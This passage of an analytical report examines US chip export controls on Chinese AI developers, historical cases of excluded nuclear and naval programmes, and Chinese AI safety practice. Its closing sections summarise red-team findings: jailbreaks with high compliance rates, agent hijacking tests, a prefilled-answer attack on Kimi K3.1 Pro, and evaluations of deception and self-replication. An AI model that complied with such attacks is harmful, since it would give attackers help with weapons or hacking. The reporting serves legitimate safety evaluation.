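A longer interval between releases widens the average gap even if each new model is no further behind the frontier at release. If every model is released six months behind the frontier and the next one comes six months later, the lag averages nine months. With a year between releases, it averages twelve. However, the estimate comes from unnamed people, and a company that wants cheaper access to chips has a reason to overstate its difficulties.

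### How much distillation explains

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation and named six, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. The same month, Anthropic said it had seen almost 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were part of distillation campaigns, compared with the 16 million it had reported earlier.

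An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that the government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Moonshot denied in July that K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited its own architecture. Chan wants governments and companies to prevent distillation campaigns, but he argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers.

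K3's results are uneven, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so much weaker at attacking software. American developers block many requests for that kind of help, so a model trained on their models' answers would have less to learn from. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less for cyberattacks, or had less compute for that training.

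The crackdown on distillation provides better evidence. Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out. The delay and Moonshot's switch to other models both suggest that distillation matters to Chinese developers. But the delay is only one case, and it doesn't show how good GLM-5.5 would have been without any distillation.

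### More efficient methods

Chinese developers have also learned to get more from each chip. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each word or fragment of text. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Developers also store those numbers less precisely. Using 4 bits for each instead of 16 cuts the memory required to a quarter, sometimes with a small loss of quality.

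Scarcity probably encouraged this work. Chan says efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese companies than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". In late November, with GLM-5.5 delayed, Z.ai released a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times as large.

Efficient methods can reduce the effect of the controls without cancelling it. American companies can read the same papers, use the methods on many more chips, and search for new methods with more compute. A Chinese company therefore narrows the gap only while its methods are better than its American rivals', and publishing them shortens that time.

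### Whether the controls sped up self-reliance

China's largest state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion, or $47 billion, in 2024. The second increase was larger, but the fund was already growing before then.

Equipment figures from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, and output figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics show no obvious jump across the whole industry after 2022.

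| | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of chipmaking equipment in China | $13 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| Chips made in China | 174 billion | 359 billion | 451 billion |

Both figures roughly doubled in the three years before the controls and grew more slowly in the three years that included them. But 2018 to 2021 is a poor baseline, because the restrictions on Huawei had already alarmed Beijing and a worldwide shortage during the pandemic raised demand for every kind of chip. Some of the later equipment purchases were also stockpiling, like Iraq's early orders for centrifuge parts. The output figures also don't distinguish chips used in washing machines from those that train AI models.

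Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market. By 2025, domestic chips had 41%, about half of it Huawei's. Part of this rise comes from the fall in imports. For example, if a country uses 10 domestic and 90 imported chips, and controls cut the imports to 14, the domestic share rises from 10% to 42% even if local factories make no more than before. But domestic production has risen too. For 2026, Huawei expected to produce 750,000 of its newest chips, and Cambricon, a smaller rival, planned to deliver 500,000.

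Chip factories remain China's weak point. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, but they must use older lithography machines. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks it is years away from commercial use. He concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Anthropic answers that China still cannot make enough memory or advanced chips. Both can be right, since China can try harder to make chips and still fall further behind a competitor that is growing faster.

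Studies of individual firms suggest that restrictions change how companies innovate more than they improve the results. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had diverged. In fields where they had diverged, Chinese firms produced more patents but became less productive and less valuable. A 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola, Mattoo and Timmis found that American restrictions reduced the quality of the targeted Chinese firms' patents. Most of this evidence predates the AI chip controls, and patents are a rough measure of progress in an industry that keeps many of its methods secret.

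The controls have also hurt companies on the leading side. In a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva found that affected American suppliers lost about $130 billion in combined market value. These suppliers cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, which left more of the market to Chinese suppliers.

### What Chinese executives say

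Chinese executives mostly say the chip shortage is real. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He said serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

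Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's move to its own chips, which counts against the idea that the controls drive that move. Such executives have an incentive to overstate the effect of the controls, because they want more chips and can blame a shortage for being behind. Chinese officials have the opposite incentive, since they would like Washington to believe that the controls are useless.

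Beijing's response to relaxed controls is more informative. After the United States allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. By then the government apparently preferred to protect demand for domestic chips, even though Chinese AI developers were short of compute. This is the best sign that the controls have hardened Chinese policy, because a government that only wanted the strongest models soon would have taken the chips. But the H20 was old and deliberately weakened, so it was easy to refuse.

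The controls seem to have intensified China's push for self-sufficiency, mainly in chipmaking, but there is little sign yet that they have started a race for superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, with a focus on semiconductors. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to spread AI through industry and public services and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

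### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how hard China would have worked on AI without the controls. A simple comparison of the years before and after October 2022 is especially misleading because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months after the rules came out. Governments and companies everywhere then put far more money into AI, and China would have done so even without the controls.

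European companies could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, but none kept as close to the American frontier as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. So talent and money matter a great deal, and with more chips China might well have drawn level. But if China had been able to buy all the chips it wanted, it might have spent less on Huawei and more on Nvidia, which would have made it easier to cut off later.

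Washington tightened the controls in response to Chinese progress, closing loopholes after Chinese companies had used them successfully. A strong Chinese model therefore often came shortly before a tighter rule. Anyone who compared only the dates could wrongly conclude that tighter rules lead to faster Chinese progress.

### What would settle it

The November rule should provide a better test. Researchers could compare developers that rent compute abroad with those that train at home to see whether denial makes companies less careful and, if they used unpublished tests like CAISI's, how much it slows them. If the developers that rent abroad fell several months further behind during 2027 and the others did not, that would clearly show that compute controls work when the government enforces them. If K4 appeared early in the year and came within six months of the frontier, the claim that loopholes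 explain China's success would look much weaker. Researchers would have to account for the simultaneous crackdown on distillation, perhaps by comparing companies that rented equal amounts of compute but relied on American models to different degrees.

Comparing Chinese state funding for restricted goods with funding for goods that remained available could show whether the controls hardened the race. The same comparison would work for CoCom. High-bandwidth memory, for example, is restricted, while many of the Japanese chemicals used to print circuits remained available. If funding for both rose at about the same rate, China was probably following its older plans, or reacting to ChatGPT like everyone else.

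## Whether excluded programmes have been less safe

Exclusion can slow a state down and still make what it builds more dangerous. An excluded state may hurry to catch up, lack safety knowledge the leader already has, or push its designs too far to make up for something it cannot get. Exclusion partly explains the 1957 fire at Britain's Windscale reactors, the loss of overloaded Japanese warships in the 1930s, and the contamination around the Soviet plutonium works at Mayak, but it explains less of each than a short summary of the events would suggest.

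### Windscale after the McMahon Act

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs and expected to keep working with the Americans after the war. The US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act, ended the partnership. Brown explains in a chapter from Harvard's Belfer Center that anyone who passed on "restricted data", which included both civilian and military information, could face the death penalty.

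Britain then built two reactors, called piles, at Windscale in north-west England to make plutonium. Each was a large block of graphite with horizontal channels that held uranium in finned aluminium cartridges. Air flowed through the channels to cool the fuel and left through a chimney about 120 metres tall.

Graphite slows neutrons down, which keeps the chain reaction going. But fast neutrons also knock carbon atoms out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy. If the graphite gets warm enough, the atoms slip back and give off heat, which can set off further releases. *Review of Potential Wigner Effect Impacts on the Irradiated Graphite* (Zhou, 2022) describes one sample in which this began below 120°C and another in which it began at about 160°C. American scientists had known of the effect since 1942. The British learned how serious it was in 1952, when one of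 their reactors heated up unexpectedly. After that, the operators regularly heated the graphite to release the energy gradually, a process called annealing.

During an annealing of Pile 1 in October 1957, the operators heated the core a second time, and by 10 October the fuel was on fire. They turned up the fans to cool it, but the extra air fed the flames. Carbon dioxide did not help. The next day Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, had water poured in and then shut off the fans, and the fire went out. It had released up to 1,800 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, and the authorities destroyed about a month's milk from the surrounding farms. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a 2026 review, reports that long-term studies found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed.

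### How much of the fire the Act explains

The best evidence against the McMahon Act is that British engineers lacked knowledge they needed. Carl Nyerscough, who managed the Pile 1 building decades later, told Digges (2005) that the British might have avoided some basic misunderstandings if they had known more about Hanford, the American plutonium works, but that the Act had made this impossible. *Windscale 1957, Lorna Arnold* (RogerBW, 2015), a review of the official history, attributes the 1957 accident mainly to ignorance of Wigner energy when the piles were designed and pressure to make tritium quickly for the British hydrogen bomb. La Radioactivité's *Windscale accident* also blames the engineers' lack of knowledge about irradiated graphite.

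Wigner energy may not have caused the fire directly. Zhou cites an American safety study that found the stored energy neither started the fire nor contributed to it. In that account, the operators' heating damaged the fuel cartridges and exposed the uranium, which can burn at about 300°C, whereas graphite has to reach 650°C. The official 1957 inquiry also blamed the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too fast. According to NEI Magazine, Arnold thought the exact cause was still uncertain and that a cartridge for making tritium might have failed first. The designers' ignorance still mattered, because the operators were heating the pile only to release the stored energy, and the pile had too few instruments for the job.

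Some safety knowledge still crossed the Atlantic despite the Act. U.S. State Department records describe an informal 1948 agreement that allowed the United States, Britain and Canada to exchange information on a list of subjects, including health and safety. Washington interpreted the list narrowly. American scientists also warned the British about stored energy, but the piles were already under construction.

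Britain fitted filters to its piles because of a visit to the United States. In 1947 Terence Price, a young physicist, calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire, and he asked for filters. The head of the design committee dismissed the idea as silly because two tons of air went up the chimney every second. Then Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Britain's atomic research laboratory, returned from the visit convinced that the piles needed filters. The chimneys were already so tall that builders had to put the filters at the top, and engineers called them Cockcroft's follies. During the 1957 fire, the filters caught most of the radioactive dust, though not the iodine gas.

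The choice of air cooling made the fire worse but had little to do with the Act. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) explains that a water-cooled reactor would have needed a large empty area around it in case the water supply failed, and Britain did not have the land. The United States also ran air-cooled graphite reactors, at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven.

Haste played a part from the beginning. In 1950, managers decided to trim the fins of the fuel cartridges because the aluminium was absorbing too many neutrons. Lowry (2017) recounts that staff did this at the pile because the timetable left no time to return the cartridges to the factory. In the mid-1950s, Britain changed the cartridges again to make tritium, reducing the cooling fins and running the fuel hotter. Technical staff warned of the danger, but their superiors overruled them.

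Exclusion only partly explains the hurry. Britain wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could prevent it, and hoped that a successful test would persuade the United States to resume cooperation. But it would probably have built plutonium reactors even without being excluded. Brown dates the first British plans for making plutonium to September 1945, almost a year before the Act, and the U.S. Department of State recorded that Britain announced its large reactors while the two governments were still negotiating a new agreement.

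The Act did not cause the poor management either. By 1957, Windscale's staff had annealed the piles at least seven times, yet the operator in charge had no written guidance except a memo of fewer than a hundred words. The staff could have written a proper procedure from their own experience. Exclusion made the original design worse and added to the pressure to produce tritium, but British managers knew enough by 1957 to have made the fire much less likely.

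Exclusion also affected the aftermath. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full inquiry report secret, partly because publishing it might have damaged the nuclear partnership he was rebuilding with Washington. A state that hopes to regain access has a reason to hide its accidents from the country excluding it, even though that country could help it prevent more.

### Japan's top-heavy warships

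The naval treaties allowed Japan less tonnage than its main rivals, so its navy tried to get more fighting power out of every ton. Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru* describes how this affected one class of small ships. The London treaty of 1930 limited Japan's total destroyer tonnage but not ships under 600 tons. The navy therefore cancelled a planned class of 1,000-ton destroyers and ordered the Chidori class of torpedo boats, which were small enough to be exempt. It wanted them to do a destroyer's work, with three 12.7-centimetre guns and four torpedo tubes.

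After launching the first boat, the shipyard found that it was 30 tons too heavy and its centre of gravity 30 centimetres too high. In trials in 1933, it rolled more than 30 degrees during a gentle turn at 28 knots. The navy added bulges to the hull, tested the boat again and accepted it. The third boat, the *Tomozuru*, entered service on 24 February 1934 and capsized in rough weather on 12 March, killing 100 men. It was carrying all its torpedoes but little of the fuel and water that would have lowered its centre of gravity.

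The treaty limit clearly contributed to this accident, since the Japanese navy would otherwise have built a larger ship. But the treaty did not require the navy to put so many weapons on a small one. After the disaster, the navy refitted the class with lighter guns and half as many torpedo tubes, and Navypedia gives the rebuilt boats a top speed of 28 knots instead of 30. The navy could have built a safe ship under the same limit from the start if it had accepted a less powerful ship.

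The treaties explain less of the damage to the Fourth Fleet. On 26 September 1935, a typhoon caught the fleet during exercises about 250 miles off north-eastern Japan and broke the bows off two destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and the *Yugiri*. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* attributes the damage to weak hulls, and the weak hulls to pressure under the Washington treaty to arm each ship heavily. But Japan designed these destroyers in the 1920s, when no treaty limited destroyer tonnage. It wanted powerful destroyers to make up for the battleships the treaty did not allow it, but it could have given them stronger and heavier hulls.

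The navy also had a warning. In July 1935, an officer investigated wrinkles in the plating of a sister ship, concluded that the hull was far too weak and advised the navy to reconsider sending ships of this type to the exercises. His superior refused, because the discovery would have embarrassed the navy, and had only that one ship strengthened. After the typhoon, the navy hid what had happened but repaired the rest of the fleet, finishing in 1938.

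Small warships also capsized without any such limit. Evening Post's *All Hands Lost* (1934) recalls that the Japanese destroyer *Sawarabi* sank in December 1932, killing 104 men. Japan had built it in the early 1920s, before the London treaty. In December 1944, the US Navy lost three destroyers and more than 700 men in a typhoon near the Philippines. Two of the ships dated from the treaty years, but the third was a wartime design that no treaty had limited. Like the *Tomozuru* ten years earlier, all three were low on fuel, and they had not taken on enough seawater to make up for the lost weight. Kobayashi points out that the Americans could not have learned from the Japanese accidents, because Japan had kept the causes secret. Secrecy between rivals can therefore deprive the stronger side of safety knowledge too.

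### Mayak and the American monopoly

The Soviet Union is the clearest example of haste. After the United States used atomic bombs in August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build one. According to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, the first reactor at Mayak, in the Urals, started in June 1948 and the site produced its first plutonium concentrate in February 1949. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

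The historian Zhores Medvedev describes how the timetable endangered workers. Early in 1949, the reactor's aluminium tubes began to leak, and the managers had to unload the fuel. They did not have enough uranium for a second load, so they had workers recover the highly radioactive fuel through the reactor hall, where it exposed them to large doses. From 1949, Mayak also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their drinking water.

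Haste under the American monopoly explains Mayak's conduct in 1949 much better than its later conduct. The monopoly ended with the Soviet test, but Mayak went on dumping waste in the river for years. On 29 September 1957, a waste tank exploded after its cooling failed, and more than 10,000 people had to leave their homes over the following months and years. The Soviet authorities had adopted general radiation rules in 1948 and chose to break them, so a lack of safety knowledge was not the main problem. A government that used prison labour and punished complaints might have broken those rules even without an American lead, though perhaps not on the same scale.

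### Accidents on the leading side

The United States led in nuclear technology throughout this period and also had serious accidents. On 11 September 1957, a fire at Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that shaped plutonium for bombs, burned through the building's filters. The Mayak explosion came 18 days later, and the Windscale fire 11 days after that.

Hanford released an estimated total of about 27,000 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, 15 times as much as the Windscale fire, mostly in normal operation and mostly in 1945. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing the used fuel for another 40 days before dissolving it would have cut the release to about 3% of that amount. The Americans were ahead in 1945, but they too needed plutonium urgently and did not wait.

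That excuse does not apply to other American accidents. In January 1961, an experimental army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed three men. The same month, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. By then the United States had thousands of warheads, several times as many as the Soviet Union.

*Airborne Radioiodine* lists four reactor accidents that released enough iodine to matter for public health: Windscale, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Windscale and Chernobyl happened in countries that the United States had shut out of its nuclear work. Three Mile Island happened in the United States, and Fukushima in Japan, which had bought American reactor technology. The accidents were not equally bad, though. La Radioactivité places Three Mile Island at the same severity level as Windscale,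 but Three Mile Island's containment building kept in almost all the iodine.

### When rivals share safety devices

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when states share safety technology with their rivals, using American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. His main example is the permissive action link, a lock for nuclear weapons. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described it in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it.

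The United States refused similar help to China in the 1990s. It also withheld the locks from Pakistan after 2001, although it spent about $100 million on training and equipment to help guard Pakistan's weapons. Hostility alone cannot explain these decisions, because the Soviet Union in 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, was a far more dangerous enemy than China was in the early 1990s.

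Ding's explanation is that sharing some safety technologies requires more contact than sharing others. A speech was enough to pass on the idea of a coded lock. But engineers build a modern lock deep into the warhead so that a thief cannot bypass it, and helping another state install one would require discussing how the warhead works. The helper might reveal its own designs, and the recipient would have to reveal its weak points. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Scientists who already know each other can find out what help is possible without giving away secrets, and much of their knowledge is unwritten practical skill.

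Civilian reactors show why written instructions are not enough. In the late 1960s, Spanish engineers worked with the American company Westinghouse to start up the Zorita reactor. According to *Atomic Technologies and Nuclear Safety Practices in Spain During the 1960s*, test results in December 1967 differed from the calculated values, and the Spanish team made its own corrections. The Americans also learned that some safety rules were hard to standardise. A British team at Hanford might have learned about annealing in the same way.

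American and Russian scientists had that kind of contact after the Cold War. Their weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material, and from 1994 a formal agreement let them exchange information on warhead safety. Contact with China was more limited. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the 1990s, when American and Chinese laboratories began to cooperate. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), he recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. This cooperation stopped after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing warhead designs.

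Ding's explanation fits these cases well, but politics and law also influenced them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons, which made lawyers wary of giving Pakistan anything that went inside a warhead. China is one of the five, so the treaty was much less of an obstacle to helping it. It is also hard to tell how much the American disclosure changed Soviet weapons, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want tight control.

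Some contact continues. In July 2026, Chinese and American experts met at the nuclear security centre that their countries opened near Beijing ten years ago, although rivalry has derailed the official programme (NTI (2026), which co-hosted the meeting). RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that technical help with AI safety could also advance China's capabilities, and suggests that risk management procedures and incident reporting may be safer subjects. These are also easy to write down. If Ding is right, the safety knowledge that the coalition could most easily share is also the kind that the excluded state could most easily work out for itself.

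### Whether safer weapons invite wider use

Some officials and scholars worry that a state with safer weapons will deploy more of them or keep them ready to fire, as with risk compensation in the race models. Suppose a state keeps ten warheads ready, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year, for a total annual risk of about 0.1%. If locks cut the risk per warhead by 90% but the state then keeps 200 ready, the total risk doubles to about 0.2%.

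The American record is consistent with this worry. The United States began fitting locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because Congress was alarmed at how loosely the country controlled those on allied aircraft and missiles. The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe grew from about 3,000 in 1960 to more than 7,000 by 1971. But the United States had planned much of this increase before the locks existed, because it feared an attack by larger Soviet conventional forces. The locks probably made the deployments easier to accept politically, but without them the United States might have sent many of the same weapons with weaker control.

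### What a handful of accidents can prove

Windscale, the *Tomozuru* and Mayak are well known because of their accidents, and starting from accidents means overlooking excluded programmes that ran safely. For example, the McMahon Act also shut out France, which ran an air-cooled graphite reactor at Marcoule from 1956 to 1968 without a fire on the scale of Windscale's. Starting from accidents also leaves out latecomers that had access to foreign technology. Schmidt Sciences quotes Ding on China's "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, two fields in which it bought from and worked with foreign companies.

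| | Serious accident | No accident on that scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shut out of the leader's nuclear work | Windscale, Mayak | Marcoule |
| Leading, or with access to the leader's technology | Three Mile Island, Fukushima | Chinese civil nuclear power |

One accident can prove little, as a rough calculation shows. The two air-cooled Windscale piles ran for a combined 13 years, and the eight similar but water-cooled reactors at Hanford for about 140. If all ten were equally likely to have a core fire in any year, and exactly one had a fire, the chance that it would be at Windscale is 13 in 153, or 8.5%. This seems to be modest evidence that Windscale was more dangerous, but its value depends on how many comparisons are made. If a historian examined ten unrelated pairs of programmes, each with the same 8.5% chance of a misleading result, the chance of at least one misleading result would be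 59%. The difference in cooling also makes it hard to say how much exclusion contributed.

The closest thing to a fair statistical test is a study of ordinary industry. McLean and Whang's *Do sanctions spell disaster?* argues that economic sanctions affect accidents in two opposite ways. Factories do less work, which leaves fewer chances for an accident, but they also earn less and cut spending on safety. Democratic governments have more reason to enforce safety rules because voters can remove them from office. McLean and Whang find that sanctions increase the damage from accidents only in non-democracies.

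That result would be worrying for China, but it may not apply to AI, because it concerns companies that lose revenue and Chinese AI companies have mainly lost access to chips. Windscale also shows that a democratic government can neglect safety when it keeps a programme secret, because voters do not know what to object to.

A better study would list every nuclear programme from the start, including those with no known accident, and count accidents per year of operation. It would also include near misses, because disasters are too rare to compare. The most useful cases would be countries that lost or regained access for reasons unrelated to their safety. In 1958, for example, the United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain but did not offer France the same terms. Historians could compare how often fuel failed or alarms went off in British and French reactors before and after that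 year. They would have to separate the effect of American help from that of Britain's reforms after the 1957 Windscale fire, which included a new nuclear inspectorate.

Civil aviation would provide more data, because airlines make thousands of flights and record even minor faults. American sanctions restricted Iran's purchases of Western aircraft and spare parts for decades. A nuclear deal eased them in January 2016, and the United States restored them in 2018. If engine failures and emergency landings per flight fell while the sanctions were eased and rose again afterwards, but did not change in the same way in neighbouring countries, that would be good evidence that the sanctions had made flying more dangerous. Researchers would need to compare aircraft of the same age and type, because buying new planes would by itself reduce faults.

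## How Chinese AI developers handle safety under the controls

No Chinese AI system has had an accident comparable to Windscale, so the evidence comes from what companies publish and how their models behave in tests. The leading American companies do better on both, but how much better depends on the type of risk and on how testers run the models.

### What the companies publish

As of 2025, only three of the top 13 Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results, according to Anthropic, which competes with these companies. None had published tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These figures exclude any unpublished tests, including thorough ones whose results went only to a regulator.

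The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, compares companies more broadly. Seven outside experts, one of them from Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The table also includes scores from the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

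| Company | Do the chip controls target it? | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | No | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Yes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral (France) | No | Not graded | 0.33 |

None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, a document listing which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. However, the index partly measures openness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and they received the four lowest scores.

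### What outside testers found

The most widely quoted test appears in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. AI agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

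R1-0528 is now an old model, and the 94% figure covers only requests that used the jailbreak. The tests also had a political purpose. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official complained in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI had tested the original R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months.

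Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did. Anthropic gives no percentages, and a refusal rate doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

CAISI's July 2026 tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had more mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. But the model never refused in ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

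These comparisons favour the American models in one respect. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the filters their developers add for the public, but it downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers without extra filters. The results fairly represent what a user gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but they are a poorer guide to how carefully Z.ai trained the model. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

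No developer has solved the problem of jailbreaks. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But safeguards differ greatly in strength. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for some types of request.

### Moonshot's change of course

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The assessment was small and covered only cyber skills, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

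Three months later, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than K3.

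In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research group FAR.AI published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. A company that hosts its own model can prevent users from doing this, but nobody can once the weights are public.

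UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that K3.1 Pro refused none of the cyber tasks. On three new simulated networks, it matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot's measures made K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at hacking, but it was still better at it than K3, and its weights were public.

### Rules, commitments and research in China

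In some ways, Chinese law requires more of AI developers than American law does. China has kept a register of algorithms since 2022, and its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers such a service to the public. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, an early draft of the 2023 rules would have required all training data to reflect "core socialist values", which would have set companies back by months.

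For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires a developer to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those in a test sample. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates core socialist values.

Since then, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, has not rushed to issue more binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The regulator relies on a national risk framework that it updates every year. The Carnegie Endowment said the 2025 edition is not binding but may preview later standards and regulations.

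The third edition came out in September 2026, the month Beijing rejected Amodei's pacing plan. It covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety company, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

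In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment found very similar to those of companies elsewhere. More recently, ByteDance has created a safety department and Z.ai has released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

Some of the most detailed safety research in China comes from outside the leading companies. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for seven dangers, including help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. The lab uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates this work and adds ways to reduce the risks.

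Concordia AI runs a public monitor of models from 15 developers worldwide. In its first report, from late 2025, only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80 for safeguards, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but protection against loss of control was not. The safeguards finding agrees with CAISI's results and is harder to dismiss as American politics.

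China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals severely constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Training a model to reliably refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, for instance, would satisfy a Chinese censor but would not make the model less useful to a terrorist.

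### What the chip controls could explain

The controls could weaken safety most directly by leaving too little compute for it. Researchers in China complained to Lawfare about the shortage of compute, and some safety measures need a lot of it. For example, if a filter that checks every answer adds 10% to the compute needed to serve each customer, a company whose chips are fully occupied can serve about 9% fewer customers.

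But many of the missing measures require little or no compute. A safety framework or a whistleblower policy needs no chips, and testing a finished model takes far less compute than training it. A shortage of compute might explain why a company has weaker filters, but not why it hasn't written down what it would do about a dangerous model.

A company that is behind may also release models sooner and give away the weights to attract users. The controls encourage this by keeping Chinese companies behind and limiting how many customers they can serve. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies host the model, but also let anyone remove the safeguards.

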